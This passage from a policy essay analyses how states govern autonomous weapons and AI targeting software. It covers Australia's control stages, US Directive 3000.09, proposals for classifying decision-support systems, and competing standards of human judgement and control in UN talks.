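Before deployment, the government still approves the operation and units train for it. For systems that act too fast for people to follow, Devitt suggests that commanders also watch simulations at reduced speed and work through each decision, including the probabilities behind it. For slow systems, such as uncrewed craft on long undersea surveillance missions, the simulation would speed events up so that people stay attentive. These simulations could teach operators a good deal about how a system behaves. However, Sanders expects the real test to come when operators use a system in a situation new to them, and a simulation contains only the situations that somebody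 thought to include.

In the eighth stage, an officer authorises the flight. The checks before a mission might change little for autonomous aircraft. The Canberra Working Group's *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS*, which scholars and practitioners began at a meeting in April 2019, compares the checks for a crewed bomber, a remotely piloted aircraft and a future autonomous one. All three need the same checks of engines, fuel, sensors, communications and software updates, and the same information on weapons, weather, intelligence and tasking. For the autonomous aircraft, staff must also confirm its backups and program its operating parameters, including the criteria for engaging a target.

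An Authorising Officer signs a crewed or remotely piloted aircraft out to its captain, who can still refuse to attack after take-off. An autonomous aircraft has no captain, so the group makes the Authorising Officer responsible for ensuring that every check has taken place. One person then has a clear duty before the flight, but nobody can change the plan during it as a captain could. The munition's engagement criteria therefore have to cover whatever a captain might have noticed.

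Investigators can ask a soldier why he fired, but the munition's camera and computer are destroyed when it explodes. Unless it transmits its data first, investigators may not be able to recover the image that its model classified as a launcher. Australia's system requires an auditable record of decisions. Devitt proposes that autonomous systems record their actions and pass the record to the commander when communications resume. This works for a surveillance boat that returns, but not for a weapon that destroys itself. The army would therefore have to decide during design what the munition must transmit before impact, and during planning whether to use it where jamming could block the transmission.

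### Whether a person must approve each strike

Sanders infers from the system that, with the right design and controls on deployment, a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes without any human intervention after the decision to deploy it. The reasoning is that the law requires attackers to verify targets, judge proportionality and take precautions, and that people can do much of this work before launch. If the facts they relied on still hold at the moment of attack, or if the weapon breaks off the attack when they don't, further approval might not be legally required.

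The United States has taken a compatible position. In 2025 it told the expert group that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of the law of armed conflict, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Even if the law does not impose this particular standard, staff would still have to show that their checks before launch were enough for the attack that followed.

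Facts change during the munition's flight. Suppose that at ten o'clock staff judge that destroying a launcher would justify the risk to two herders' huts nearby. Twenty minutes later, the launcher's crew agrees to surrender. The munition's camera might detect a person walking into the blast area, but it cannot detect that the strike has lost its military value. Sanders accepts that the value of a strike varies with the time, the place and the wider military situation. She proposes a control, set during programming or deployment, that prevents strikes when these factors cannot be assessed adequately. This preserves the inference, but it may exclude many of the attacks for which a commander would want the munition.

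There may be more scope for using autonomous weapons at sea. McLaughlin (2021), in *Some Legal Aspects of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that the key legal question is whether a weapon can distinguish civilians from combatants, rather than whether it is under meaningful human control. The sea contains fewer kinds of object than a city, and a database could list the known vessels. It could also record that a passenger liner had become an enemy troop transport and therefore a lawful target. Somebody would have to update the entry again if the liner returned to civilian service while the weapon was out of contact.

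Sari (2026) challenges the inference more directly, arguing that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object selected for engagement and continues until that target has been identified. Staff who approve a search for "rocket launchers" have not verified the vehicle that the munition finds half an hour later, so they cannot fully discharge the duty when they activate the munition. Sari's argument does not by itself require a person to approve every strike, because people and machines may each perform parts of the verification. But a force that wants to use the munition without further approval would have to show how verification continues during the flight and defend its reliance on software for that task.

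Commanders have a practical reason to want earlier controls to be enough. Deane-Peter Baker, an ethicist who helped lead the Canberra group, told Powell in *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban* that keeping a human in the loop requires a reliable communications link to the weapon. If the enemy is jamming that link, a rule that someone must approve each strike may leave the munition useless. But this does not make the earlier controls adequate, and where they are inadequate, the lawful choice may be not to launch the munition.

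Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" to make decisions before launch more thorough. Like an advance care directive in medicine, which records how a patient wants to be treated if they become unable to decide, it would set out what an autonomous system may do when people cannot intervene. A team that includes the commander, lawyers, technologists and operational experts would first test scenarios without the pressure of combat. The directive would then describe the weapon, its authorised missions and operating conditions, the commander's goals and tolerance of risk, and who is responsible for which functions. Devitt argues that any justified use of such weapons should have a directive to explain the justification and allow scrutiny, but does not argue that the weapons are justified.

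The medical comparison is seriously limited because patients make directives about their own bodies, while a commander's directive puts other people at risk, such as the herders in the huts, who have not consented. The case for a commander's directive therefore rests on careful deliberation and a clear record, not on consent. Devitt also acknowledges that a directive may not fully explain a system's behaviour if the system acts unexpectedly.

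### Relabelling and lost responsibility

Sanders's first criticism is that the system mostly describes what a modern armed force already does when it buys and uses weapons. This makes it easy to understand and cheap to follow, but a ministry could adopt it by just adding nine headings to its existing paperwork. Sanders expects the system to be prone to failure if nobody receives resources to examine the particular problems of autonomy. Moyes (2019) similarly criticizes the expert group's principle that the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons. Moyes argues that the principle adds nothing in itself, and that such assertions can become a "comfortable mantra" for states.

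Sanders replies that the familiar structure is useful because states can now attach specific legal standards to it. This is persuasive, since the loitering munition needs changes at almost every stage and the nine headings help to show where. But Australia has to make those changes before it can claim the benefit. One way to check would be to compare the munition's file with the rifle's. The munition's file should contain a required level of recognition accuracy, conditions for breaking off an attack and a plan for preserving data. If the two files differ only in the name of the weapon, the army has not changed its process.

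The second criticism concerns responsibility. When many people take part in a decision, each has a chance to catch an error, but each may also assume that someone else is responsible for legal compliance. Suppose the munition destroys a farm truck and kills the driver. Everyone involved can give a reason why the death was not their fault. The engineers point out that the model passed its tests. The legal reviewer had approved it only for open country, the staff officer who drew the search area used a map that did not show the farm, and the commander relied on the staff.

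Devitt and Copeland also warn of the opposite problem, the "moral crumple zone", in which the human operator is blamed for an error that the wider system produced. Both problems can occur in the same case, so that the soldier who launched the munition is punished while the people who set its limits are not.

Sanders replies that people could make the same complaint about any modern military process organised this way, and that the remedy is to state clearly who is responsible for what. The first point is true but does not help the driver's family. The second would help if the army had required a named officer to confirm that the search area contained no farms. Investigators could then establish whether that officer had failed to check or had received a bad map. Devitt's directive would go further by separating the functions that are the manufacturer's responsibility from the behaviour that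 the commander authorises. Devitt also suggests that the higher commander should generally understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility for deployment.

Clear duties help less when everyone performs them properly and the model still makes an error that nobody predicted. The Canberra Working Group holds people responsible for the effects they intend and for unintended effects they could foresee, which might leave nobody responsible for such an error. A better reading is that an officer who knows the model sometimes misidentifies trucks can foresee that it may hit one, even without knowing which. Whoever accepted that error rate should then have to defend the decision. The expert group's draft text of December 2025, CCW GGE (2025), is consistent with this reading. It treats responsibility as something to consider across a weapon's life cycle, and would require states to ensure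 individual accountability through a responsible chain of human command.

### Degrees of risk and differences between states

Australia's nine stages show where controls belong but not how strict they should be. The Canberra Working Group proposes a general rule that the greater the risk to civilians, the more senior the officer who authorises the weapon should be, and the closer the authorisation should be to the attack. The group would also limit how long a weapon may operate autonomously. Under this rule, a junior officer might approve a search of several hours over empty sea, while a senior officer might approve only ten minutes near a town. The group gives no figures, so each state would have to set its own.

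States may set these controls very differently. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the differences matter in a coalition, where autonomous weapons may operate alongside those of allies. If an Australian commander asks an ally to attack with its own loitering munition, that weapon has not been through Australia's design, testing or legal review. Before relying on it, the commander would need to find out what restrictions the ally's reviewers imposed.

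## Deciding which AI systems the stricter controls cover

Australia's nine stages apply to weapons, so officials must first decide whether a piece of software counts as one. Their decision determines which reviews and approvals it needs. A loitering munition obviously needs those for weapons. A program that only suggests where to send the munition may go through the procedures for office software, even though an error in either can kill the same people.

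The United States has a detailed official test in Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that when the directive first appeared in 2012, no other country had published such a detailed policy. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, explains that the directive bans no weapons, though many people, including some in the Pentagon, believe it bans some. It only identifies the systems with enough autonomy to need an extra review. Misclassifying a weapon therefore does not make it illegal, but may let it enter service without that review.

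### What the directive counts as autonomous

The directive, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, sorts weapons by what an operator still has to decide after activating them. The definitions below follow its glossary, as reproduced in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) in AGORA, a database of AI policies; the examples are illustrations.

| Category | Definition | Example |
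|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | A munition that searches an area for any rocket launcher and attacks the one it finds |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | An autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and stop an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable | A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can halt it |
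| Semi-autonomous | By design, engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | A missile that homes in on a tank its crew has chosen |

A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets by itself, alert the operator to them, prioritize the selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which targets it attacks. Homing missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that makes the seeker likely to find only the selected target when it switches on.

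Many hard cases depend on what counts as a "specific target group". The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. If staff send a loitering munition to look for rocket launchers, they have named a class of target but have not selected any, so the munition is autonomous. If an operator picks out one launcher on a screen and the munition circles until the road is clear, it is semi-autonomous. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, read the 2012 version in a similar way, and did not count munitions as autonomous if they wait for the right moment to attack a target a person has designated.

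The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, or autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

Four other groups of weapons must follow the directive's rules on design and testing but do not need the senior review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. The second and third are operator-supervised weapons that defend either crewed installations and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, or deployed vehicles and vessels that have no crew. These defensive weapons may select only materiel, meaning equipment rather than people. The fourth is autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel.

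These exemptions depend on how a force uses the weapon as well as how engineers built it. A gun that shoots down missiles over a base could lose its exemption if the base commander set it to fire at people approaching the fence. The directive bars senior commanders of operations from using or modifying weapons in ways that fall outside the exemptions without specific approval. It also calls for officials to document each decision that a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding, so someone can check the reasoning later.

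### A revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum known as NSPM-11 gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. No new version had appeared in public sources by early December, though the department may have issued one. The 2023 text is the latest known version.

The order worried some members of Congress. Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked Secretary Hegseth how the department would limit the risks of a revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned in his letter that fewer safeguards and disrupted reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian harm. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate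 Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes two attempts to influence the revision through the annual defence bill. The House version requires the Pentagon to update the directive but gives it more discretion than the Senate draft, which was not certain to pass.

The Pentagon is bringing its drone programmes together under a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The milestones it describes include career fields for robotics, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but not a new directive. Unless the department changes the definitions first, those in the 2023 directive will determine which of the command's weapons need senior review.

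### Software that recommends targets

Suppose a program ranks 200 vehicles by how likely they are to be carrying enemy weapons. The commander sees the top ten and approves attacks on three. The program helps determine which vehicles the force destroys and which 190 the commander never sees. If the fourth-ranked vehicle is a farmer's truck, the commander may catch the error, but the truck was considered for attack only because the program ranked it so high.

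This program can avoid senior review under the directive in two ways. If it runs on a separate computer in a headquarters, officials can decide that it is not a weapon system, and the directive does not apply. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does include alerting operators to targets and ranking those targets, but only as functions of a weapon system. If officials instead counted the program as part of the weapon it serves, the result would be a semi-autonomous system, which is exempt from senior review but still subject to the directive's rules on testing, operators' displays and human judgement.

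Outside the directive, the program would still come under the department's software rules and its six responsible AI tenets, which call for oversight, verification and monitoring. But those tenets are guidance in a 2021 memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office questioned one official from each of ten AI projects, which included tools that identify targets automatically. Four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. The sample is small, since there are more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, but the result suggests that the guidance is a weak substitute for a binding review.

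*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating targeting software as a weapon. It would apply the directive's test of autonomy to any "agent", whether inside a munition or in the software that directs a force. A ranking program would fail this test if a commander had to approve each attack. But the paper also says the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, which would include the ranking program and much else. These are different tests, one of autonomy and the other of contribution to force. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers to update the existing definitions.

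### Classifying systems by their technical behaviour

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) propose stricter oversight for AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems (AI-LAWS), which they define by how a system works. To qualify, a system must meet two criteria. First, it must depend on machine learning in a way that creates risks particular to AI, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar surroundings or getting worse after deployment. Second, at least one function that needs AI must contribute to decisions or advice on lethal force with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a person supervises it.

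AI-LAWS include armed drones as well as systems that are not weapons in the ordinary sense, such as Israel's Lavender and the Pentagon's Project Maven. Grouping them together makes technical sense because a trained model will make much the same mistakes in unfamiliar terrain whether its output goes to a warhead or to an officer's screen. The Israeli Harpy of the late 1980s, a munition that homes in on radar signals, would not qualify because its simple tracking functions behave predictably.

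Simmons-Edler and colleagues also object that labels such as "fully autonomous" may not cover a munition that switches between human-authorised and AI-executed attacks. This objection is weaker against Directive 3000.09, which requires senior review for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes unless a defensive or non-lethal exemption applies. Their argument about advisory software is stronger because the directive has no equivalent provision for it.

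The technical test also has gaps. The Patriot batteries that hit friendly forces in 2003 followed rules that engineers had written by hand, so they would not meet the first criterion. A targeting office could also rank suspects without machine learning, using a fixed formula that gives them points for the phone numbers they called, and the list could be as dangerous as one from a trained model. It is also unclear how the criteria would treat a weapon whose makers used machine learning to find its firing thresholds and then installed them as fixed code.

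### Grading a system's contribution to force

Under a contribution test, the stricter controls cover any system whose output helps determine whom or what a force attacks, when, or by what means. That includes the trained model, the points formula and the Patriot, but the test is too broad. A weather forecast may influence the timing of an air strike, and a forecast of spare parts may determine whether the aircraft can take off. Few people would want a military lawyer to review either as a weapon, so the test needs to distinguish between degrees of contribution.

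In *Project Governance for Defense Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Molloy (2021), a US Army major, sorts projects into five categories by their possible consequences: autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons, targeting information systems, safety-critical systems, systems that raise privacy concerns, and business process systems. The weapons form tier one, which Directive 3000.09 already governs. Systems that produce targeting information or carry a significant safety risk form tier two, for which an AI ethics committee would oversee a formal risk management process. Projects with low consequences would move faster.

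Molloy wants this assessment to begin before development because developers of AI systems make some decisions that users used to make. Officials would first ask whether a project's expected benefits outweigh its risks within a stated range of uses. If not, they would narrow the range or drop the project. They would record the result in an "Ethical Issues Report" and update it throughout the project. Staff would also score the project for technical reliability and for the risks of misuse or unintended use, biased data, inadequate training data and excessive data collection.

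Molloy relies on a utilitarian comparison of benefits and harms, partly because it is the easiest approach to quantify. This is a reasonable way to decide where reviewers should spend their time, but it cannot determine whether a use is lawful, because a force may not deliberately attack civilians whatever the expected benefit.

An essay in The Cove proposes a finer classification for Australia, which would publish a matrix with three dimensions:

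- **Targeting phase:** intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance; target development; target acquisition; target engagement; or assessment of effects.
- **Tempo:** deliberate, dynamic or time-sensitive.
- **AI role:** decision support, recommendation, or recommendation with execution.

This gives 45 combinations, and doctrine would set out a procedure for commanders to follow in each. The essay deliberately leaves these procedures unspecified. For example, when AI recommends a target days ahead, a rule might require an analyst to read the original intelligence behind the recommendation. In a time-sensitive engagement there may be no time for that, so the rule would have to restrict the system beforehand or forbid its use.

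The matrix can distinguish between uses of the same program better than Molloy's tiers can. But it has no dimension for the harm an error could cause, so a program that recommends attacks on radar stations in a desert might share a cell with one that recommends attacks on people in a town. Suppliers could also easily manipulate the border between decision support and recommendation, for example by removing the word "recommended" from a ranked list and describing the list as a way of sorting data.

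### Five systems under each test

The table applies the tests to five systems. It assumes that the intelligence summariser helps prepare target files, and that the ranking tool and the loitering munition use trained models. The last two columns are approximate because neither proposal discusses these systems.

| System | Directive 3000.09 | AI-LAWS criteria | Contribution to force | Molloy's category | The Cove's matrix |
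|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll assistant | Outside | No | None | Business process, with privacy concerns | No cell |
| Parts-forecasting model | Outside | No | Remote | Business process, or safety-critical | No cell |
| Intelligence summariser | Outside | Yes, if its summaries amount to advice on lethal force | Indirect but possibly decisive | Targeting information | Intelligence or target development; decision support |
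| Target-ranking tool | Outside if separate from a weapon | Yes | Direct | Targeting information | Target development or acquisition; recommendation |
| Loitering munition that picks its own target | Autonomous | Yes | Direct | Weapon | Engagement; recommendation with execution |

The tests do not differ on the payroll assistant or the munition. They differ most on the ranking tool, which every approach except the directive's would single out for closer control. The directive's test is whether a system is a weapon, while the other approaches are based on the advice that leads to a weapon's use.

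The summariser is harder to classify. An analyst might give it 400 intercepted messages about a house, including one in which a neighbour mentions that a family has moved into the upper floor. If the summary leaves this out, the commander may approve a strike at night believing that the house contains only fighters. The omission would then have affected the judgement of proportionality, even though the software never named a target. The same omission would be a minor fault in a history of the region, so the program's classification has to depend on what the summary is used for.

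The rules on force should not apply to every system in a high tier. For example, if a parts-forecasting model predicts that a helicopter's gearbox will last another hundred hours and the gearbox fails after ten, the crew may die. Molloy would be right to treat that forecast as safety-critical. But the remedy is engineering tests and inspections. Legal advice on distinguishing civilians from combatants would not reduce the risk.

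It makes sense to use contribution to decide whether the rules on force apply, and the other two tests to decide what reviewers should examine. A ranking tool built on a trained model needs testing in each new environment, while one that uses a fixed formula needs its formula examined. If either could launch an attack without a commander's approval, reviewers would also have to examine how it stops.

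### Electronic jammers under common rules

A broad test can also cover too many systems. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026) makes this complaint about electronic warfare (EW). The author, whose company works on the jammers in question, has a commercial interest in lighter rules.

An ordinary jammer compares a signal with a library of known threats and gives a programmed response. A "cognitive" jammer can classify an unfamiliar signal, choose a response and learn from the result, so its behaviour may change within hours. The author considers Australia's traceability requirement appropriate for AI in a lethal attack but unachievable for a jammer that learns in the field. The author also expects personally accountable officials to refuse to field a system they cannot predict. Unlike killing someone, jamming a drone's control link is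 usually reversible.

The article cites a 2025 exercise in Estonia in which about ten drone operators put two NATO battalions out of action in half a day. The exercise is good evidence that armies need better defences against drones, but not that Australian policy has kept any jammer out of service. The policy also calls for proportionate controls, so a jammer need not undergo the same tests as a missile. Much depends on how officials interpret "traceable". Engineers may be unable to follow a decision through a large model's parameters, but they could still have the jammer record the signals it received, the responses it chose and the version of the model it was running.

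The American exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force offers a possible compromise. An autonomous jammer used only against drones would probably not need senior review, although the directive would still require testing and suitable controls for its operators. Australia could similarly keep jammers within its policy but require lighter traceability for them. The author accepts that jammers can disrupt civilian communications, so they would still need limits on where and when they transmit.

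A jammer can also become part of a lethal attack. If it locates a drone's pilot from the pilot's transmissions and passes the location to an artillery battery, its software is helping to choose a person to kill, and the argument based on reversible effects no longer applies.

### When an office model moves into targeting

A general-purpose language model can change roles in this way even if its code stays the same. An armed force might buy one to draft letters. An analyst then tries it on intercepted messages, and a targeting officer pastes the summaries into target files. A month later, the officer asks it to rank the people in those files by importance. The model was at first outside The Cove's matrix, then supported decisions, and now makes recommendations, perhaps all under the same contract.

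Existing review triggers would not reliably catch this. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review when changes to an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the original approval. The list is sensible, but the requirement would not apply to a language model that never counted as a weapon.

The essay in The Cove proposes a new legal review when a supplier updates, retrains or replaces the model in a decision-support system. The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic in 2026 showed that replacement is a real possibility. But the proposal would not require a review in the example, where the officer has only found a new use for the existing model. Molloy's list of risks includes unintended uses of a system that works properly, but project staff have to foresee those uses, which is difficult with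 a model that will attempt almost any request.

A counter-drone memo that Hegseth signed in September 2026 has a more useful rule. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, once a weapon has had a safety review for a particular use, the services may repeat the review only if a significant change has introduced a new risk. The rule is meant to speed up approvals, but its principle can also justify another review when the use changes. Each approval would then cover a particular model for a particular task, so approval for office work would not extend to work on target files.

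For the letter-writing model, staff should revisit the classification at any of these points:

- its output first enters a target file or influences an estimate of civilian harm;
- it moves from summarising to ranking, or gains the ability to send an order to a weapon;
- staff apply it to a different kind of target, a new region or a faster tempo;
- the supplier or the armed force changes the model, its data or its instructions.

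A correction to the model's spelling would not need a full review, but a new version that extracts names differently might, because it could attach an intercepted conversation to the wrong person. Someone would have to run both versions on the same files and compare the results before deciding whether a full review is needed.

Somebody also has to notice the change. In the Government Accountability Office's survey, three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff about responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. A small central office is unlikely to discover what one targeting officer has pasted into a file. The targeting cell could find out more easily if every file had to name the software that produced or summarised its evidence. A legal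 adviser who saw an office model named in the file could ask the analysts to go back to the original messages before the commander decided.

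## Choosing a standard of human control

After officials classify a loitering munition as an autonomous weapon, they still have to decide what people must do before and during its flight. Most official formulas pair an adjective such as "appropriate" or "meaningful" with a noun such as "judgement", "involvement" or "control". The choice of noun matters because a commander can exercise judgement before launch and then have no further influence on the weapon, whereas "control" suggests that the commander can still affect what it does.

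### What the formulas require

The American directive on autonomous weapons requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area they intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. For the munition that searches for rocket launchers for 40 minutes, an American designer would need to provide a time limit, a boundary and a display that trained operators can understand. The commander would have to judge that the search was lawful and worth its risks, but nobody would have to approve the particular launcher the munition found. The directive doesn't specify how much judgement is appropriate, and the United States wants to leave that open. In UN talks in September 2026, it sought flexibility on human judgement even in a non-binding text,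 according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

The British standard is "context-appropriate human involvement", which the Ministry of Defence applies through JSP 936, its 2024 directive on dependable AI. British policy rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without such involvement. This may mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. A designer therefore has to work out what people will do in each intended setting, and a commander who moves a weapon from a desert to a farming valley has to check whether the arrangement is still suitable. But "involvement" is a weak word, because it covers an officer who watches a video feed but cannot stop the attack.

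British diplomats have described a more demanding standard. They argued that a person must make the legal judgement and put it into effect through controls on the system and on how and where forces use it, according to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the expert group's last session.

The governability principle in NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use for AI calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and for the ability to detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Designers therefore have to build in a way to shut the system down, and commanders need someone who can tell when to use it. The principle leaves open whether a munition may keep searching for targets after jamming has cut it off from that person.

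The 2023 Political Declaration, a non-binding, American-led agreement on military AI, contains a similar safeguard. It also calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses, including weapons, and for personnel to exercise "appropriate care". At the expert group's last session, Pakistan's delegation explained the limit of such wording by distinguishing care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A commander may check every map before launch and still be unable to call the munition back if the crew of the targeted launcher surrenders.

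Many campaigners prefer "meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, argues that people can be meaningfully responsible for weapons only if they have such control over them, and believes that many complex systems could never meet this standard. The standard would put the heaviest burden on designers, who might have to reject a more accurate model because its users could not understand or predict it. A commander would have to refuse a weapon on the same grounds. But "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", since it could require a person to approve every strike or only to set effective limits. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, told the expert group that the law does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon. In the ICRC's view, people must control the weapon's effects in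 the circumstances of a specific attack.

### Limits on the weapon, limits on its surroundings and supervision

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) takes a more practical approach. The report, a joint project by the ICRC and SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, starts from the fact that whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, where or when. This makes the law harder to apply. Proportionality requires a value judgement, but the weapon compares sensor readings with a programmed target profile, and the facts behind the judgement may change after launch. People must also be able to foresee a weapon's effects to limit them, which is especially difficult if the weapon keeps learning during its mission.

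Boulanin and colleagues conclude that users need a combination of three kinds of control. In the table, the munition and the failures are illustrations.

| Kind of control | Possible measures | For the munition | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the weapon | Restrict its task, targets, duration, area and effects; provide deactivation and fail-safes | Search only for launchers, for 40 minutes, inside a marked area | The model mistakes a farm truck for a launcher |
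| Limits on its surroundings | Use it where there are no civilians, or keep them out during the operation | Broadcast warnings and close the road into the valley | Herders never hear the warning |
| Human supervision | Let a person watch the weapon and intervene | Send video to an operator who can abort the attack | Jamming cuts the link, or the operator has too little time |

Stricter use of one control can partly make up for weakness in another. If staff expect jamming, they can shorten the flight and reduce the search area. If they cannot keep civilians out, they can insist on a working video link. Unlike the standard "appropriate", these are specific decisions that a commander can make, record and defend afterwards. They still leave room for disagreement. Boulanin and colleagues propose "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects as the legal test, but they give no maximum area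 or duration that would satisfy it.

How long a weapon may search also depends on when an attack legally begins. On one view, it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues argue that it begins when the weapon is activated, because from then on the weapon directly endangers anyone in its area who fits the target profile. Staff would then have to consider the whole area before launch, including the farm at its far edge. That would make it harder to justify a long search over varied terrain as a single attack.

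At a workshop in 2019, experts disagreed about whether better technology could remove the need for these controls. Some thought a sufficiently sophisticated weapon would need less control from its user during an attack. Others argued that the law requires people to make value judgements in context, whatever the weapon can do. In practice, both groups accepted the three kinds of control as a minimum. A state can therefore adopt these controls now without settling the disagreement, but it will have to settle it if engineers produce a much better model and ask to relax the limits.

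### Deciding before launch or at each attack

Reaching Critical Will reported that in 2025 the expert group's chair asked governments whether people always had to exercise control when a weapon selected and engaged a target, or could do so earlier. By the last session, even Norway and Pakistan, which wanted strong wording, accepted that control need not be constant or direct. The remaining dispute was whether a decision before launch could be enough by itself.

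Singapore's example of air defence supports early control. Missiles may arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully, so requiring human control throughout would defeat the purpose of the system. Israel argued that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, operating limits, mission planning and activation. It objected to wording that might require a human determination for each use. Baker pointed out that jamming also supports early control. If jamming cuts the link and the munition cannot attack without it, the soldiers under fire from the rocket launcher suffer.

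Norway replied that a decision before activation is only sometimes enough, because the duty of constant care requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Pakistan criticised a draft under which people could exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine" that the use would be lawful. It feared that this determination would replace control. A state that decided in good faith that an attack would be lawful could meet the requirement even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards.

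The same reply applies to jamming, because circumstances can change regardless of whether the link works. Commanders often know before launch that they may lose the link, so they can choose a smaller area, a shorter flight or a different weapon, although this may mean giving up a military advantage.

The case for a human decision on each attack is partly legal, since a person might recognise a surrender that the software was not built to detect. There is also a moral argument, based on dignity, that anyone who decides to kill a person ought to recognise them as a human being whose life is a reason not to attack. A munition only matches sensor data to a profile, so on this view leaving the decision to it wrongs the person killed, even if the strike is accurate and lawful.

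The best reply is that many ordinary attacks would also fail this test. Gunners fire at people they have never seen, and an officer who approves a hundred blurred images a day may give little thought to any of them. If a machine mistook fewer civilians for fighters, requiring a human decision would lead to the deaths of some of the people whose dignity the rule was meant to protect. Russia made a related claim at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It said that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm that the law of armed conflict addresses, but gave no figures. The comparison with artillery is also imperfect, because an officer chooses when and where the shells will land.

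The dignity argument supports a ban on autonomous weapons that target people more than it supports a rule that somebody must approve every attack on a radar station. The ICRC wants such a ban, but mainly for other reasons. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that these weapons would probably endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering fighters. The ICRC also fears that police forces, criminals and armed groups would acquire them. It would limit attacks on objects to those that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank is unlikely to change its status, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians by the afternoon. It helps that these reasons do not depend on dignity, because the dignity argument has trouble with the rocket launcher, where the munition is aimed at a vehicle but would also kill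 the crew without anyone having considered them individually.

Ireland proposed a middle position, which Norway amended. It would require people to judge whether the use was lawful and to "retain the capacity to give effect to such judgments", including when changed circumstances required a new one. Singapore thought similar wording implied constant control. Norway answered that people need to be able to act only when the law requires them to make a judgement. This seems the most useful of the proposed standards. Sailors could let an air-defence gun fire without approving each shot, provided they could stop it when a friendly aircraft approached. The munition would need either a link through which staff could cancel the attack or limits tight enough to make a relevant change in circumstances unlikely. The standard would not treat human approval as a goal in itself, and a person with a few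 seconds and poor information may add little protection.

### From draft elements to the November conference

The expert group had been working since 2024 on elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. At the group's September 2025 session, 42 states delivered a joint statement calling the chair's draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations" (quoted in Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*). Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) called the statement one of the highlights of the session.

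The draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), combined prohibitions with regulations. It prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with the law of armed conflict. It also prohibited their use if people could not anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires. For other weapons, states "should" ensure human judgement and control by measures that included:

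- limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- preventing the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning;
- making it possible to deactivate the weapon in time, or building in self-destruction or a similar mechanism.

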